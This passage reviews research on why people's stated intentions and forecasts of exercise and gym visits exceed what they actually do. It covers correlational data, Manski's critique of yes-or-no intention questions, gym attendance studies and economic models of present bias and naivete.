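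A correlation of 0.41 means that intentions account for about 17% of the variance in exercise (0.41² ≈ 0.17). The remaining 83% is unexplained variance. It doesn't measure how many people failed to exercise as they intended, or how far they fell short, though some researchers treat it as the size of the intention-behaviour gap. Jekauc and colleagues distinguish this approach from the four-group method.

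This is because a correlation measures whether people who intend to exercise more than others also do exercise more than others. It does not measure any overall difference between intentions and behaviour. In the earlier gym example, group A's predictions correlated perfectly with their visits, although every member went four times fewer than predicted.

The same is true of yes-or-no measures. If each "yes" is scored as 1 and each "no" as 0, Rhodes and de Bruijn's four groups give a correlation of about 0.38, with 78% of people intending to be active and 44% being active. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, suppose 35 of the 50 who intend to exercise do so, as do 15 of the 50 who don't intend to. The correlation is almost the same, at 0.40, but the number who exercise now equals the number who intended to. Using intentions to forecast how many people will exercise would therefore give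 the correct total for the hypothetical group, but an overestimate of 34 percentage points in Rhodes and de Bruijn's data.

Part of the correlation also arises because people who already exercise tend to intend to continue, and most of them do. Rhodes and Yao (2015), in *Models accounting for intention-behavior discordance in the physical activity domain*, report that the correlation between intention and physical activity falls from 0.48 to 0.22 after allowing for past activity. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report similar figures for a wider range of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies and 0.22 in the 239 that allowed for past behaviour. A forecaster who already has people's attendance records will therefore learn less from their intentions than the unadjusted correlation suggests.

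### Experiments that change intentions

A correlation also doesn't show how much people's behaviour would change if their intentions became stronger, as Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (2016). Measuring that requires experiments that change some people's intentions and not others'. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 such experiments on many kinds of behaviour. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group or to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, and later compared what the two groups did.

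The usual measure of such effects is *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. On average, the treatments changed intentions by a *d* of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If the standard deviation of gym members' monthly visits were 4, a *d* of 0.36 would be about one and a half extra visits a month.

The effect on exercise may be smaller. Conner and Norman's 2025 review describes a meta-analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which intentions changed by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15. It also describes a meta-analysis of 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, in which intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

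The 0.36 change in behaviour is measured relative to how much people's behaviour varies, and the 0.66 change in intention relative to how much their intentions vary. The two figures have different units, so dividing them doesn't show that people carried out 55% of what they newly intended. Webb and Sheeran also included only experiments in which the treatment had significantly changed intentions. Some of those experiments probably passed this test partly by luck, which would make the average change in intention look larger than it was.

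Some of the change in behaviour may also have come from something other than intentions. In 15 further experiments, the treatments barely affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps by making people more confident. Intentions do seem to have mattered, since the experiments that changed them more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. But a clear rise in stated intentions after a fitness campaign could easily come with very little extra exercise.

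### Manski's objection

People can judge their own chances correctly even when nearly half of those who intend to act fail to do so. The economist Charles Manski showed this in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, a 1989 working paper that became a journal article in 1990. He considers questions that people must answer with yes or no, such as whether they expect to have a job next October. Someone with a 60% chance of working gives the best available answer by saying yes, but four in ten such people will turn out not to be working.

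Manski made deliberately generous assumptions about the people answering. He assumed that each person knows their true chance of acting, given the information available at the time, which economists call rational expectations. They say yes if that chance is at least one half and no otherwise, which is the best policy when a mistaken yes is as bad as a mistaken no. He also assumed that the events that later help or hinder people are largely independent from one person to the next. If they were not, an epidemic that closed every gym could make everyone fail at once, even though each person had correctly put their chance of going at 80%.

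Suppose that 70% of a large group say yes. Each of them has a 50% to 100% chance of acting, so they contribute between 35% and 70% of the whole group to the share who act. The other 30% said no, so each has a 0% to 50% chance of acting, which adds between 0% and 15%. In total, anywhere from 35% to 85% of the group could act.

If a share *s* say yes, the share who act can be anywhere from *s*/2 to (1 + *s*)/2. This range is 50 percentage points wide whatever the value of *s*. In one of Manski's examples, everybody has a 51% chance of acting. All of them say yes and only 51% act, so there is a gap of 49 percentage points between intentions and behaviour even though nobody has made a bad prediction.

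The exercise surveys fall within these limits. In Rhodes and de Bruijn's figures, 78% of participants intended to be active, so between 39% and 89% could have been active under these limits, and 44% were. Each group also falls within its own limit, since 54% of intenders were active, above the minimum of one half, and 9% of non-intenders were, below the maximum of one half. In the update, about 52% of intenders were active, only just above the minimum. The pooled figures alone therefore don't rule out that every participant predicted their own behaviour as well as anyone could.

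Many of Rhodes and de Bruijn's intenders probably said they intended to be active even though they had less than an even chance of doing so. Of the intenders, 54% were active. If all of them had at least a 50% chance, at most one in ten can have had a chance of 90% or more, because one tenth at 90% and the rest at exactly 50% already average 54%. But intenders usually include people who exercise every week and are very likely to continue, and these people probably make up more than a tenth of the group.

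Even that would not prove that they mispredicted. Manski assumed that people interpret questions about what they "intend", "expect" or "are likely" to do as asking for the same prediction, but a person can sincerely intend to exercise while thinking she has a 40% chance of doing so.

### Which data escape the objection

Yes-or-no answers can still be evidence against accurate prediction if fewer than half of the people who say yes go on to act. Manski looked for such cases in a survey of Americans who had left high school in 1972. In autumn 1973, they said what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, as were 42% of those who did not expect to be. Both figures are consistent with accurate prediction, since most of the first group and fewer than half of the second were working. But only about 16% of the men and women who expected to be taking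 vocational or technical courses were doing so. Manski could not think of a single event that would have kept so many of them from taking courses.

A survey of fertility gave a similarly mixed result. By 1975, 66% of the women who said in 1970 that they intended to have more children had done so, but only 41% of those who intended to have their next child within two years did so in that time. People seem to have been better at predicting whether they would have another child than when, although having a child by a given date is only partly under anyone's control. Manski declined to explain the failures after the fact and called for research on how people answer such questions.

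Asking for probabilities avoids the problem more directly, because people don't have to round their chances to yes or no. If everyone in a large group gives a correct probability, the average answer should match the share who act, again provided that no common event affects them all. Manski's defence therefore doesn't explain why students who were 74% certain of finishing their school tasks on time met that deadline for 37% of them. It also doesn't apply to people who gave percentages for household projects and outings.

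Offering "uncertain" as a third answer helps less than asking for a probability, because one person may use it for chances between 40% and 60% and another for anything between 10% and 90%. In 1989, Manski noted that surveys very rarely asked for probabilities, apparently because researchers doubted that people could answer sensibly. Manski (2004) was still advocating such questions, and argued that economists should combine data on people's choices with the probabilities they report.

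A shortfall from a predicted count, such as the number of gym visits next month, is much harder to explain without bias than a shortfall from a yes-or-no prediction. But unbiased people can still fall short on average unless they report the average number they expect. Suppose a member has a 60% chance of going three times next week and a 40% chance of being called away and not going at all. Her most likely number of visits is three, but her average is 1.8. If she answers "three", she will fall short on average even though she understands her situation perfectly.

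## Gym members' forecasts and their recorded visits

Gyms usually log a visit when a member swipes a card, so researchers can count visits without having to ask members. Forecasts of visits can also be compared directly with the log because both are in the same units, unlike the agreement scores in the exercise surveys.

### Paying for unused visits

In their 2006 paper *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed three years of attendance and billing records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay $70 to $85 a month and go as often as they liked, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. The monthly fee was cheaper only for people who went at least eight or nine times a month.

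Members who chose the monthly contract without an employer subsidy averaged 4.4 visits a month during their first six months. They paid $17.27 a visit, when the pass would have cost them $10. Four in five would have saved money with the pass, and the average loss over a whole membership was about $600.

These members would have chosen sensibly if they had expected to go nine or ten times a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and asked the health club users among them how often they would go in the coming month. These users predicted an average of 9.50 visits, while the New England members averaged 4.17 a month.

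The two figures come from different groups of people, and nobody recorded how often the Californians went. DellaVigna and Malmendier argue that the Californians probably went about as often as the New England members, because attendance in New England varied little with age, sex or club. However, the New England average includes members who had stopped going but hadn't yet cancelled, who may be less likely to tell an interviewer that they belong to a gym. The survey therefore gives good reason to suspect a large error, but it doesn't measure how large the error was.

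The interviewers also asked people to imagine that they expected to go five times a month. Thirty then preferred the ten-visit pass. Another 18 still preferred a $70 monthly contract, even though five visits on the pass would cost only $50. Overestimating attendance is therefore probably not the only reason people choose a flat fee.

DellaVigna and Malmendier considered nine explanations. For example, a monthly contract makes each extra visit free, so people who know that they tend to skip sessions might buy one to encourage themselves to go. They would pay a lot per visit without having mispredicted anything. But by the paper's calculations, such people should also cancel within about two weeks of when they stop going. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187.

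The explanations that fit best involve members overestimating both how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel. They may expect too much self-control of themselves or overestimate how efficiently they get worthwhile chores done, and the records are consistent with either. Sales staff may also have pressed people to take the monthly contract, though that would not explain why people in a shopping mall expected to go so often. Ignorance of the alternative is a less likely reason, because one health insurance plan told its members about a special price of $6 a visit and they still paid $10.31 a visit on monthly contracts.

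### Predictions before and after a paid month

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, compared the same people's predicted and actual gym visits. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they did not regularly use a gym, and analysed data from 111. Everyone could earn $25 by going once in the first week, which gave them all a chance to find their way around. Over the next four weeks, a randomly chosen half could earn $100 by going twice a week, and 80% of them did.

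Just before and just after those four weeks, both groups predicted their visits in five later weeks. For four of the weeks, they imagined holding a coupon that paid between $1 and $7 for each day they went. They stated how many days they would go and chose between the coupon and various fixed sums of money. If someone valued a $5 coupon at $15, Acland and Levy inferred that the person expected to go about three times. After the second round of predictions, participants unexpectedly received one of the coupons, so Acland and Levy could compare their visits with their predictions for a week with a coupon and a week without.

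Before the paid month, participants predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they actually made, and after it they predicted 2 to 4 times as many. These multiples are large partly because participants hardly ever went to the gym. The error was roughly one or two visits a week.

Participants' choices between coupons and cash implied only slightly fewer visits than their direct predictions. This is some evidence that people believed their predictions, because one participant would receive what they had chosen. However, the value people put on a coupon reflects how unpleasant they find the gym and whether they want an extra push to go, as well as how often they expect to visit.

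Both groups lowered their predictions by about 0.7 visits a week between the two sessions. Predictions for a week five weeks ahead fell by just as much, so the drop was not due to the weeks being closer by the second session. Acland and Levy suggest that people may have overestimated their free time at the start of the semester and become more realistic a month later.

In the two months after the paid month, the paid group made 0.19 more visits a week than the control group, which roughly doubled their low attendance, but the difference largely disappeared after the winter break. Acland and Levy interpret the extra visits as a habit, which the paid group seem not to have foreseen. If they had, their early predictions would have included the extra visits, and they would later have lowered those predictions by as much as the control group did. Instead, for weeks without a coupon, they lowered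 them by 0.42 visits less.

Acland and Levy attribute this to *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Someone without a gym habit finds it hard to imagine wanting to go, and so underestimates how often they would go if they had one. In this experiment, projection bias alone would have made predictions too low, but other errors made them too high overall. Projection bias could also make predictions too high, for example if someone joins a gym in a burst of enthusiasm and expects it to last.

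The evidence for projection bias is weaker than the evidence for overprediction. Participants may have understood how habits form but doubted that they would go often enough to form one. They may also have discovered that they liked the gym, or made friends there. Neither the extra visits nor the difference in predictions appeared in weeks with a coupon.

### New members

New gym members have paid to start a new routine, so their expectations may be especially high. In *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2017) studied 690 new members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. A control group received a $30 gift card regardless of how often they went. Three other groups received a reward worth $30 or $60 only if they went on at least nine days in their first six weeks.

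When they joined, the members expected to go three times a week on average. The control group went about twice in the first week and about once a week by the end of the second month. The size of the error therefore depends on when it is measured, since the forecast was about one and a half times actual attendance in the first week and about three times actual attendance after two months.

The new members also estimated their chance of going at least nine times in six weeks by choosing one of five ranges. Their average estimate was 78%, taking the middle of each range, but only 48% of the control group went that often. Manski's defence of yes-or-no answers doesn't apply to probabilities like these. Of all the participants, 95% expected to go more than once a week, but 63% did so in the first month and 34% in the third.

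The rewards raised the share of members who went at least nine times by nine or ten percentage points. Yet members who knew they would be rewarded for making nine visits rated their chances of doing so about the same as the control group did. Carrera and colleagues point out that a reward for reaching a target may add little motivation for people who are already confident of reaching it.

About 45% of the new members said they had tried to establish an exercise routine before and had either never succeeded or been unable to keep it up for long, so inexperience may explain only some of the group's optimism.

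### Forecasts at different payments

Existing members have more experience on which to base a forecast. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied 1,248 people who had belonged to a university-affiliated gym in the Midwest for at least about two months. In an online survey, the members gave their best guess of how many days they would go over the next four weeks, and a goal for the same period. They then forecast how many days they would go if they were paid $1, $2, $3, $5, $7 or $12 for each day they went. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to one of these payments, usually $2, $5 or $7, and others to no payment.

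On average, members forecast 11.5 visits without payment and 17.7 at $7 a visit. Those who received no payment averaged 7.2 visits, and those who received $7 averaged 13.3. The members had averaged 6.9 visits in the four weeks before the survey, which would have been an almost exact forecast for the unpaid group.

Members accurately predicted how much being paid would increase their visits. They expected $7 a visit to add 6.2 visits, and it added 6.1. But they overestimated how often they would go without the payment by just over four visits, and their forecasts with the payment were too high by about the same amount. The ratio of actual to forecast visits was 0.63 without the payment and 0.75 with it, because the same error is a smaller share of a larger forecast. Reducing every forecast by the same percentage would therefore not work equally well with and without the payment.

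Members' goals averaged nearly 15 visits in four weeks, 3.3 more than their forecasts. They expected to fall short of their goals, but the unpaid group's actual shortfall was more than twice what members expected. The errors in individual forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.6 visits, so subtracting four visits from every forecast would still leave many of them badly wrong.

Carrera and colleagues did not reward members for accurate forecasts, because a reward could have changed both the forecasts and the visits. Suppose a member expects to go twice next week but wishes she would go four times. If she can earn $20 for a correct forecast, she may say four to give herself a reason to go more often. Her forecast would then differ from what she expected before the offer, and if she did go four times, it would be correct only because of the reward. The researchers instead assumed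 that members had no reason to misreport their beliefs.

Without a reward for accuracy, some members may have given the number of visits they hoped to make. This is less of a worry because members gave clearly higher numbers when asked separately about their goals, so they did not treat the two questions as the same.

Members' choices about money also suggest, though weakly, that they meant their forecasts. They could choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. About half chose the conditional payment, even though it could not pay more than the guaranteed one. Some presumably wanted the pressure to go. Of the people who wanted such a contract and got one, 35% missed the target. But 43% of the people who chose the 12-visit contract also chose one that would pay them only if they went 11 times or fewer. It is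 hard to see why anyone would want both, so many of the choices probably reflect confusion or a willingness to accept whatever the researchers offered.

### Showing members their record

In the first wave of the survey, half of the members saw a graph of their weekly visits over the previous 20 weeks before they made their forecasts. The graph had no effect on their forecasts or on how often they went, which suggests that members weren't too optimistic because they didn't know their past attendance.

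In the next two waves, Carrera and colleagues made the display harder to ignore. Members had to estimate their average weekly visits while looking at the graph. They also read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This version lowered members' forecasts, but they were still too high.

The plain display produced a result similar to that of the computer tutorial experiment, in which students recalled when they usually finished their work and then predicted an unusually early finish. The gym members could see their true attendance and didn't have to rely on memory, which is a problem for the view that poor memory alone explains bad predictions. However, only 340 people took part in the first wave, and half of them saw the graph, so the study could have missed a small effect.

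It is unclear which part of the enhanced version worked. Having to read a number off the graph may have made people take it seriously, or learning that others had been too optimistic may have been enough. In the second case, they would have been taking the outside view, with other members as the reference class. People might also have lowered their answers because they took the text as a hint to do so. But those who saw the enhanced version also became eight percentage points less likely to choose payments that depended on going often, which suggests that they really had become less confident.

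### Remembered visits

The same survey can show whether people remember their attendance correctly, a question the dispute over misremembered durations left open. Before seeing any graph, members estimated how many days they had been to the gym in the past 100 days. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) compared these estimates with the entry records. Members had gone on 23% of days but overestimated this by about nine percentage points, and they overestimated their future attendance by 15 points.

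In an earlier version of the paper, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023) report that just over a third of members recalled their past attendance to within five percentage points, and that 90% of the rest overestimated it. Members with larger memory errors forecast more visits than the others but then went about as often.

The table converts the remembered and recorded shares of days into visits per four weeks, so that they can be compared with the forecasts.

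| Visits in four weeks | Members' own figure | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the past 100 days | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Next four weeks, no payment | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Next four weeks, $7 a visit | 17.7 | 13.3 |

Bad memory can't explain the whole error in the unpaid forecasts, because members expected to make 2.5 more visits than they remembered making. Some increase was reasonable, because the researchers avoided university holidays when choosing the four weeks, whereas the previous 100 days may have included some. But the actual increase was only about 0.8 visits.

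Memory errors explain some of the forecast error, but how much is uncertain. If everyone had forecast the rate they remembered, the unpaid forecasts would have been 1.8 visits too high instead of 4.3, which suggests that memory accounts for about two fifths of the error. Comparing members with each other gives a smaller share. Sial and colleagues found that members whose memory error was 10 points larger had a forecast error only 3 points larger. At that rate, the average memory error of nine points would account for less than three points of the 15-point forecast error, or under a fifth. This estimate is probably too low, since careless answers to the memory question would weaken the measured relationship between the two errors.

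The relationship does not show that bad memories cause bad forecasts, either. Someone who thinks of herself as a regular gym-goer may use that belief both to fill in the days she has forgotten and to predict the days ahead. Sial and colleagues allow for this in their theory. The failure of the plain graph also suggests that correcting people's beliefs about their past visits does not automatically correct their forecasts.

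Memory may still help explain why people don't learn from experience. Sial and colleagues estimate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day they went to the gym than a day they didn't. A visit is a distinct event, so it is easier to remember than a day without one. A member who remembers most of her visits but few of her absences can keep overestimating her attendance for years.

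### Planning each visit

Members who expect to go more often than they do might benefit from deciding exactly when to go. Han and colleagues surveyed Chinese students and found that those who had made such plans were more likely to exercise, but this may be because keener students plan more. To test whether planning itself makes a difference, Carrera, Royer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 877 members of a private gym in the Midwest (*The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, 2018).

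Members in the planning group filled in a 13-day timetable, marking for each day either the hour of any workout they planned or that they would not work out. They could then add the sessions to their online calendars. The control group filled in a similar timetable with their workouts from the previous two weeks.

The planning group planned an average of 7.04 visits but made 2.33, while the control group made 2.6. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as earlier attendance, Carrera and colleagues could rule out that planning increased visits by more than about 2%. Planning did not help even the members who had said they failed to set aside time for the gym, or who thought planning might help them.

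The members seem to have filled in the timetable with some care, since they were 21 percentage points more likely to go to the gym on days they had planned to go than on other days. But each additional planned visit was associated with only 0.28 additional actual visits. The number of visits in the two weeks before the trial predicted attendance better than the number planned, although the plans still added some information.

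Similar prompts have increased flu vaccinations, health screening and voting. Carrera and colleagues suggest that planning works better for things people do once, especially when the opportunity will soon pass. Someone who misses a gym session can tell herself that she will go tomorrow. Many members may also have had routines, at the gym or elsewhere, that a timetable couldn't change. They may also have planned so many visits that no single one felt binding, or become discouraged when they fell behind. Members who made plans went to the gym on 35% of their first planned days, but on only 27% of their third.

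The difference between 7.04 and 2.33 is not a pure prediction error, because members entered plans in the timetable and may have known that they would not keep them all. As a rough comparison, members in the earlier survey forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks without payment, equivalent to 5.3 in 13 days. If the people in the planning trial had similar expectations, they planned nearly two more visits than they expected to make, and made three fewer than they expected.

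## Tedious tasks and unforeseen present bias

Gym members expect to make fewer visits than they plan, and then make fewer still. Present bias could explain this if members know that they will skip some sessions but underestimate how many. Gym records are a poor test of this explanation because members may also miss sessions for other reasons, such as a late meeting or a sore knee. Economists have therefore paid people to do dull work on a computer, which lets the economists set the pay and the dates and ask for predictions under the same conditions.

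### Present bias and naivete

In 1981, the economists Thaler and Shefrin described a person as a far-sighted *planner* and a series of *doers*, each of whom cares only about the present. For example, on Sunday the planner books a gym session for Thursday, and on Thursday a doer decides whether to go. The planner can influence the doers by setting rules or by removing some of their options in advance. The conflict between planner and doers doesn't by itself cause bad predictions, since a planner who knew the doers well would expect them to skip sessions.

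Later economists mostly use a model of a single person who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. The model multiplies every future cost and benefit by a number β (beta), usually between 0 and 1. With a β of 0.6, a benefit worth $10 next month counts as $6 today. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

Suppose that a gym visit on Thursday has an immediate cost *c*, in effort and inconvenience, and a later health benefit *b*, both measured in dollars. On Sunday both are in the future, so the member multiplies both by β. She wants her future self to go if β*b* is greater than β*c*, or simply if *b* is greater than *c*, so her present bias doesn't affect the plan. On Thursday the cost is immediate and she multiplies only the benefit by β, so she goes only if β*b* is greater than *c*.

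To predict on Sunday what she will do on Thursday, she needs a belief about how present-biased she will be. β̃ (beta tilde) is the β she expects to have. She predicts that she will go if *c* is less than β̃*b*. If *b* is $10, β is 0.6 and β̃ is 0.8, she wants to go whenever the cost is below $10, expects to go whenever it is below $8, and goes only when it is below $6. If the cost on Thursday is $7, she will stay at home, although she would have predicted going at that cost.

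Present bias therefore causes the gap between intention and behaviour, while naivete causes people to mispredict it. Economists call a present-biased person *sophisticated* if her β̃ equals her β, which means she predicts the gap correctly. Someone who is completely naive has a β̃ of 1 and expects to do everything she wants her future self to do. Anyone whose β̃ is above her β will overpredict how often she will do tedious tasks. The error reverses when the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, so the same person would underestimate how often she will order dessert.

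### Dull work for pay

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, studied 100 participants who did transcription tasks over seven weeks. *Choice Misprediction* (Koepcke, 2022), the registration of a later trial modelled on this experiment, describes the task as turning a sentence of blurry Greek characters into their English counterparts. At various wages, participants chose how many tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose when a later date arrived. The researchers could therefore compare the number of tasks people chose in advance, the number they predicted they would choose on the day, and the number they did choose that day.

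Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implied a β of 0.83. The pay came later than the work, so someone with this β deciding about work today behaves as if the wage were 17% lower. The number of tasks falls by less than 17% because each additional task is more tiresome than the one before, so a lower wage deters people only from the last few.

They predicted little or none of this drop. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood at most 24% of their present bias. This share is (1 − β̃)/(1 − β), so a β of 0.83 implies a β̃ of at least 0.96. Someone who wanted to do 50 tasks next week would predict choosing 49 or 50, but then choose about 44 or 45.

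People asked just after finishing some tasks also wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks than people asked just before. Augenblick and Rabin interpret this as projection bias. A tired person seems to assume she will also be tired next week. Acland and Levy suspected the same bias in people without a gym habit.

The experiment may have made both present bias and naivete look smaller than they usually are. Before participants made their final choices, Augenblick and Rabin reminded them of their predictions, which may have led some to choose what they had predicted. Such experiments also usually collect many choices and carry out one at random, so any given choice may not take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when their choice was certain to take effect.

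### Predictions about other people

If people did not know about present bias, they would overlook it in others too. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, tested this over four weeks with participants recruited through a Harvard laboratory, who spotted characters on a screen. Some predicted their own future choices, some predicted the other participants' average choice, and some did both.

Participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when they had to do the work immediately than when they decided in advance. They expected almost no drop in their own choices, but expected other people's to fall by about 1.4 rounds. Half of the participants who made predictions received a bonus of 10 to 40 cents for each correct one, and the results were much the same with and without it.

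The later published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* estimates participants' actual β at 0.82, the β they expected of themselves at 1.03 and the β they expected of others at 0.87. On these estimates, participants were completely naive about their own present bias but anticipated about 70% of other people's (0.13/0.18).

Fedyk found a similar difference in an accounting class at the University of San Francisco. On the first day, 57 students learned that they had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by 2 April. No two students could have the same company, so they had a reason to email early. On average, students predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days before, and about a quarter of the class missed the deadline.

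The students predicted others' behaviour much more accurately than the observers in the computer tutorial experiment, who were too pessimistic. But this survey can't show that present bias caused the delay, because students who took the inside view would also have been more optimistic about themselves than about their classmates.

### A less naive group

In a three-day online version of the experiment, however, participants seem to have foreseen more than half of their present bias. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and had predicted a reduction of 10%. Depending on the assumptions, β was between 0.70 and 0.79 and β̃ between 0.80 and 0.88. But the sample was small, with 80 of the original 138 participants in the main analysis, and the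 difference between predicted and actual present bias was not statistically reliable.

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that predicting a day ahead may be easier than predicting a week ahead. Their participants also did some of the work between choosing and predicting, which may have made them less likely to repeat their earlier answers.

Cerrone and colleagues also checked an assumption behind the earlier estimates, that people are equally present-biased about effort and money. Their participants were present-biased about effort but, on average, not about money. When the researchers analysed the data under the assumption anyway, participants looked more self-aware, with a β of 0.71 and a β̃ of 0.74. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to explain why the earlier experiments found so little self-awareness.

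### The model applied to gym visits

Carrera and colleagues fitted the same model to the gym members who had forecast their visits at different payments. They estimated an average β of 0.55, a β̃ of 0.84 and a perceived health benefit of $9.66 a visit. Members therefore understood about 36% of their present bias (0.16/0.45).

The cost of going to the gym varies from day to day, with the weather, work and how tired the member is. Carrera and colleagues assume that each day's cost is a separate random draw from an exponential distribution, in which low costs are more common than high ones. The chance that the cost is below some amount *x* is then 1 − exp(−λ*x*), where 1/λ is the average cost. A member goes when the cost is below β*b*, so over four weeks

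visits = 28[1 − exp(−λβ*b*)].

Replacing β with β̃ gives the forecast. If members also receive a payment of *p* dollars a visit, *b* becomes *b* + *p*.

With the published estimates, a member goes on days when the cost is below $5.31 (0.55 × 9.66). She expects to go when it is below $8.11 and wants to go when it is below $9.66. Unpaid members averaged 7.2 visits, which the formula matches if λ is about 0.056, making the average cost of a visit about $18. The formula then implies that members would forecast 10.2 visits, compared with the 11.5 they did forecast, and would want to make 11.7, well below their stated goals of nearly 15.

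This calculation is an illustration, because λ is set to match a single number. Carrera and colleagues estimated all their parameters together from members' forecasts, visits and valuations of the payments. The table shows how the results change with a slightly higher λ.

| Visits in four weeks | Members' figures | Formula, λ = 0.056 | Formula, λ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, no payment | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
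| Forecast, no payment | 11.5 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| Actual, $7 a visit | 13.3 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Forecast, $7 a visit | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.5 |

The higher value comes closer to three of the four figures, but gives too many unpaid visits. With either value, naivete produces an error of roughly the right size, between three and four visits. Changing the cost distribution has little effect on the main estimates. With a different one, Carrera and colleagues obtained a β of 0.51 and a β̃ of 0.82.

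Estimates from other settings vary widely. Carrera and colleagues list five other studies, with values of β from 0.31 to 0.85 and of β̃ from 0.73 to 1. In one, payday-loan borrowers had a β of 0.74 and a β̃ of 0.77, so they foresaw nearly all of their present bias. It would therefore be unwise to use a β̃ from one activity to correct predictions about another.

### Changed plans and mistaken beliefs

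People can abandon their plans without being present-biased or making any mistake. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, illustrate this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about half of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only about 20% did so on the day. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full on the day that they prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of enjoyment, and otherwise prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit. A week ahead, when they don't know how they will feel, the healthy snack is the better choice on average, because 5 × 0.2 is more than 1 × 0.8. On the day, about 80% of them will sensibly choose the unhealthy one.

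In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, workers plan to do half of a job in the first period but do an average of 45%. These data imply a β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes about how unpleasant the workers find the job and when they learn this. Strack and Taubinsky consider the experiments by Augenblick and Rabin and by Fedyk more informative, because they use wages to measure how much people dislike the work, and the value of money to those people is unlikely to change between planning the work and doing it.

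Asking for predictions also helps distinguish changed plans from prediction errors. The snack eaters in the example would correctly predict an 80% chance of choosing the unhealthy snack, so they would change their plans without mispredicting their behaviour. Augenblick and Rabin's participants, however, did not foresee what they would choose.

It is harder to rule out that people misjudge their free time or how unpleasant the activity will be. In the gym formula, β and λ appear only as a product, so forecasts and visits can't separate present bias from mistaken beliefs about cost. For example, a member with no present bias might expect a visit to cost her $21.30 on average when it really costs $32.50. Her forecasts and visits would exactly match the λ = 0.056 column of the table at both payment levels.

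How much people will pay for incentives can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a gym member expects to go eight times in four weeks, and someone offers her an extra $1 a visit. If she has no present bias, the offer is worth about $8 to her. She may go slightly more often because of it, but she would gain almost nothing from the extra visits, since she had thought them not quite worth making. If she expects to skip visits that she wants to make, the offer is worth more than $8, because it will also get her to the gym on some of those days. Optimism about her free time would make her expect more visits, but it would give her no reason to value the offer at more than she expects to earn from it.

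Members valued small payments at more than they expected to earn from them. They expected to earn $12.92 from an offer of $1 a visit, but valued it at $18.30. Some of the excess may come from a liking for any kind of offer, so Carrera and colleagues prefer a measure that leaves out the first dollar per visit. By this measure, members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit prompted by an incentive. Those who expected to fall further short of their goals tended to value the change in their behaviour more, as they should if they were aware of a self-control problem.

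This is evidence that members knew about some of their present bias, but it doesn't show that the rest of their forecast error came from present bias they didn't know about. A member could understand her present bias perfectly and still underestimate how busy she will be.

The enhanced display of past visits provides more direct evidence. Besides lowering members' forecasts, it raised the amount they would pay for the change in their behaviour, from $0.66 to about $2.02 for each $1 increase in the payment per visit. In the fitted model, β̃ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while β and the perceived benefit were almost the same in both groups. Carrera and colleagues argue that this pattern would be an unlikely coincidence if members had instead been wrong about their costs. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but members learned from the display only that others had overestimated their own attendance,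 not why. Some may have concluded that they lacked self-control when they had in fact misjudged their schedules.

Members' memories provide similar evidence. Sial and colleagues split members at the median of how much they overestimated their past attendance. Those who overestimated more would pay only $0.98 for an extra visit, compared with $2.51 for the others. The two groups had almost the same estimated β, but those who overestimated more understood about a quarter of their present bias, and the others about half. Optimism about free time might explain why people who overestimated more also forecast more visits, but not why they would pay less to change their own behaviour. Sial and colleagues conclude that such optimism can't explain all of the patterns, so it may still explain some of them.

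Mistaken expectations about free time are harder to rule out in the dull-task experiments. Someone who wrongly expects to have a free evening next Tuesday will ask for more work for that day and predict that she will choose more, then cut back when Tuesday comes. Someone completely naive about her present bias would do the same. Fedyk also found that people who were more naive about themselves than about others tended to be more optimistic about their own free time and enjoyment of the task than about other people's.

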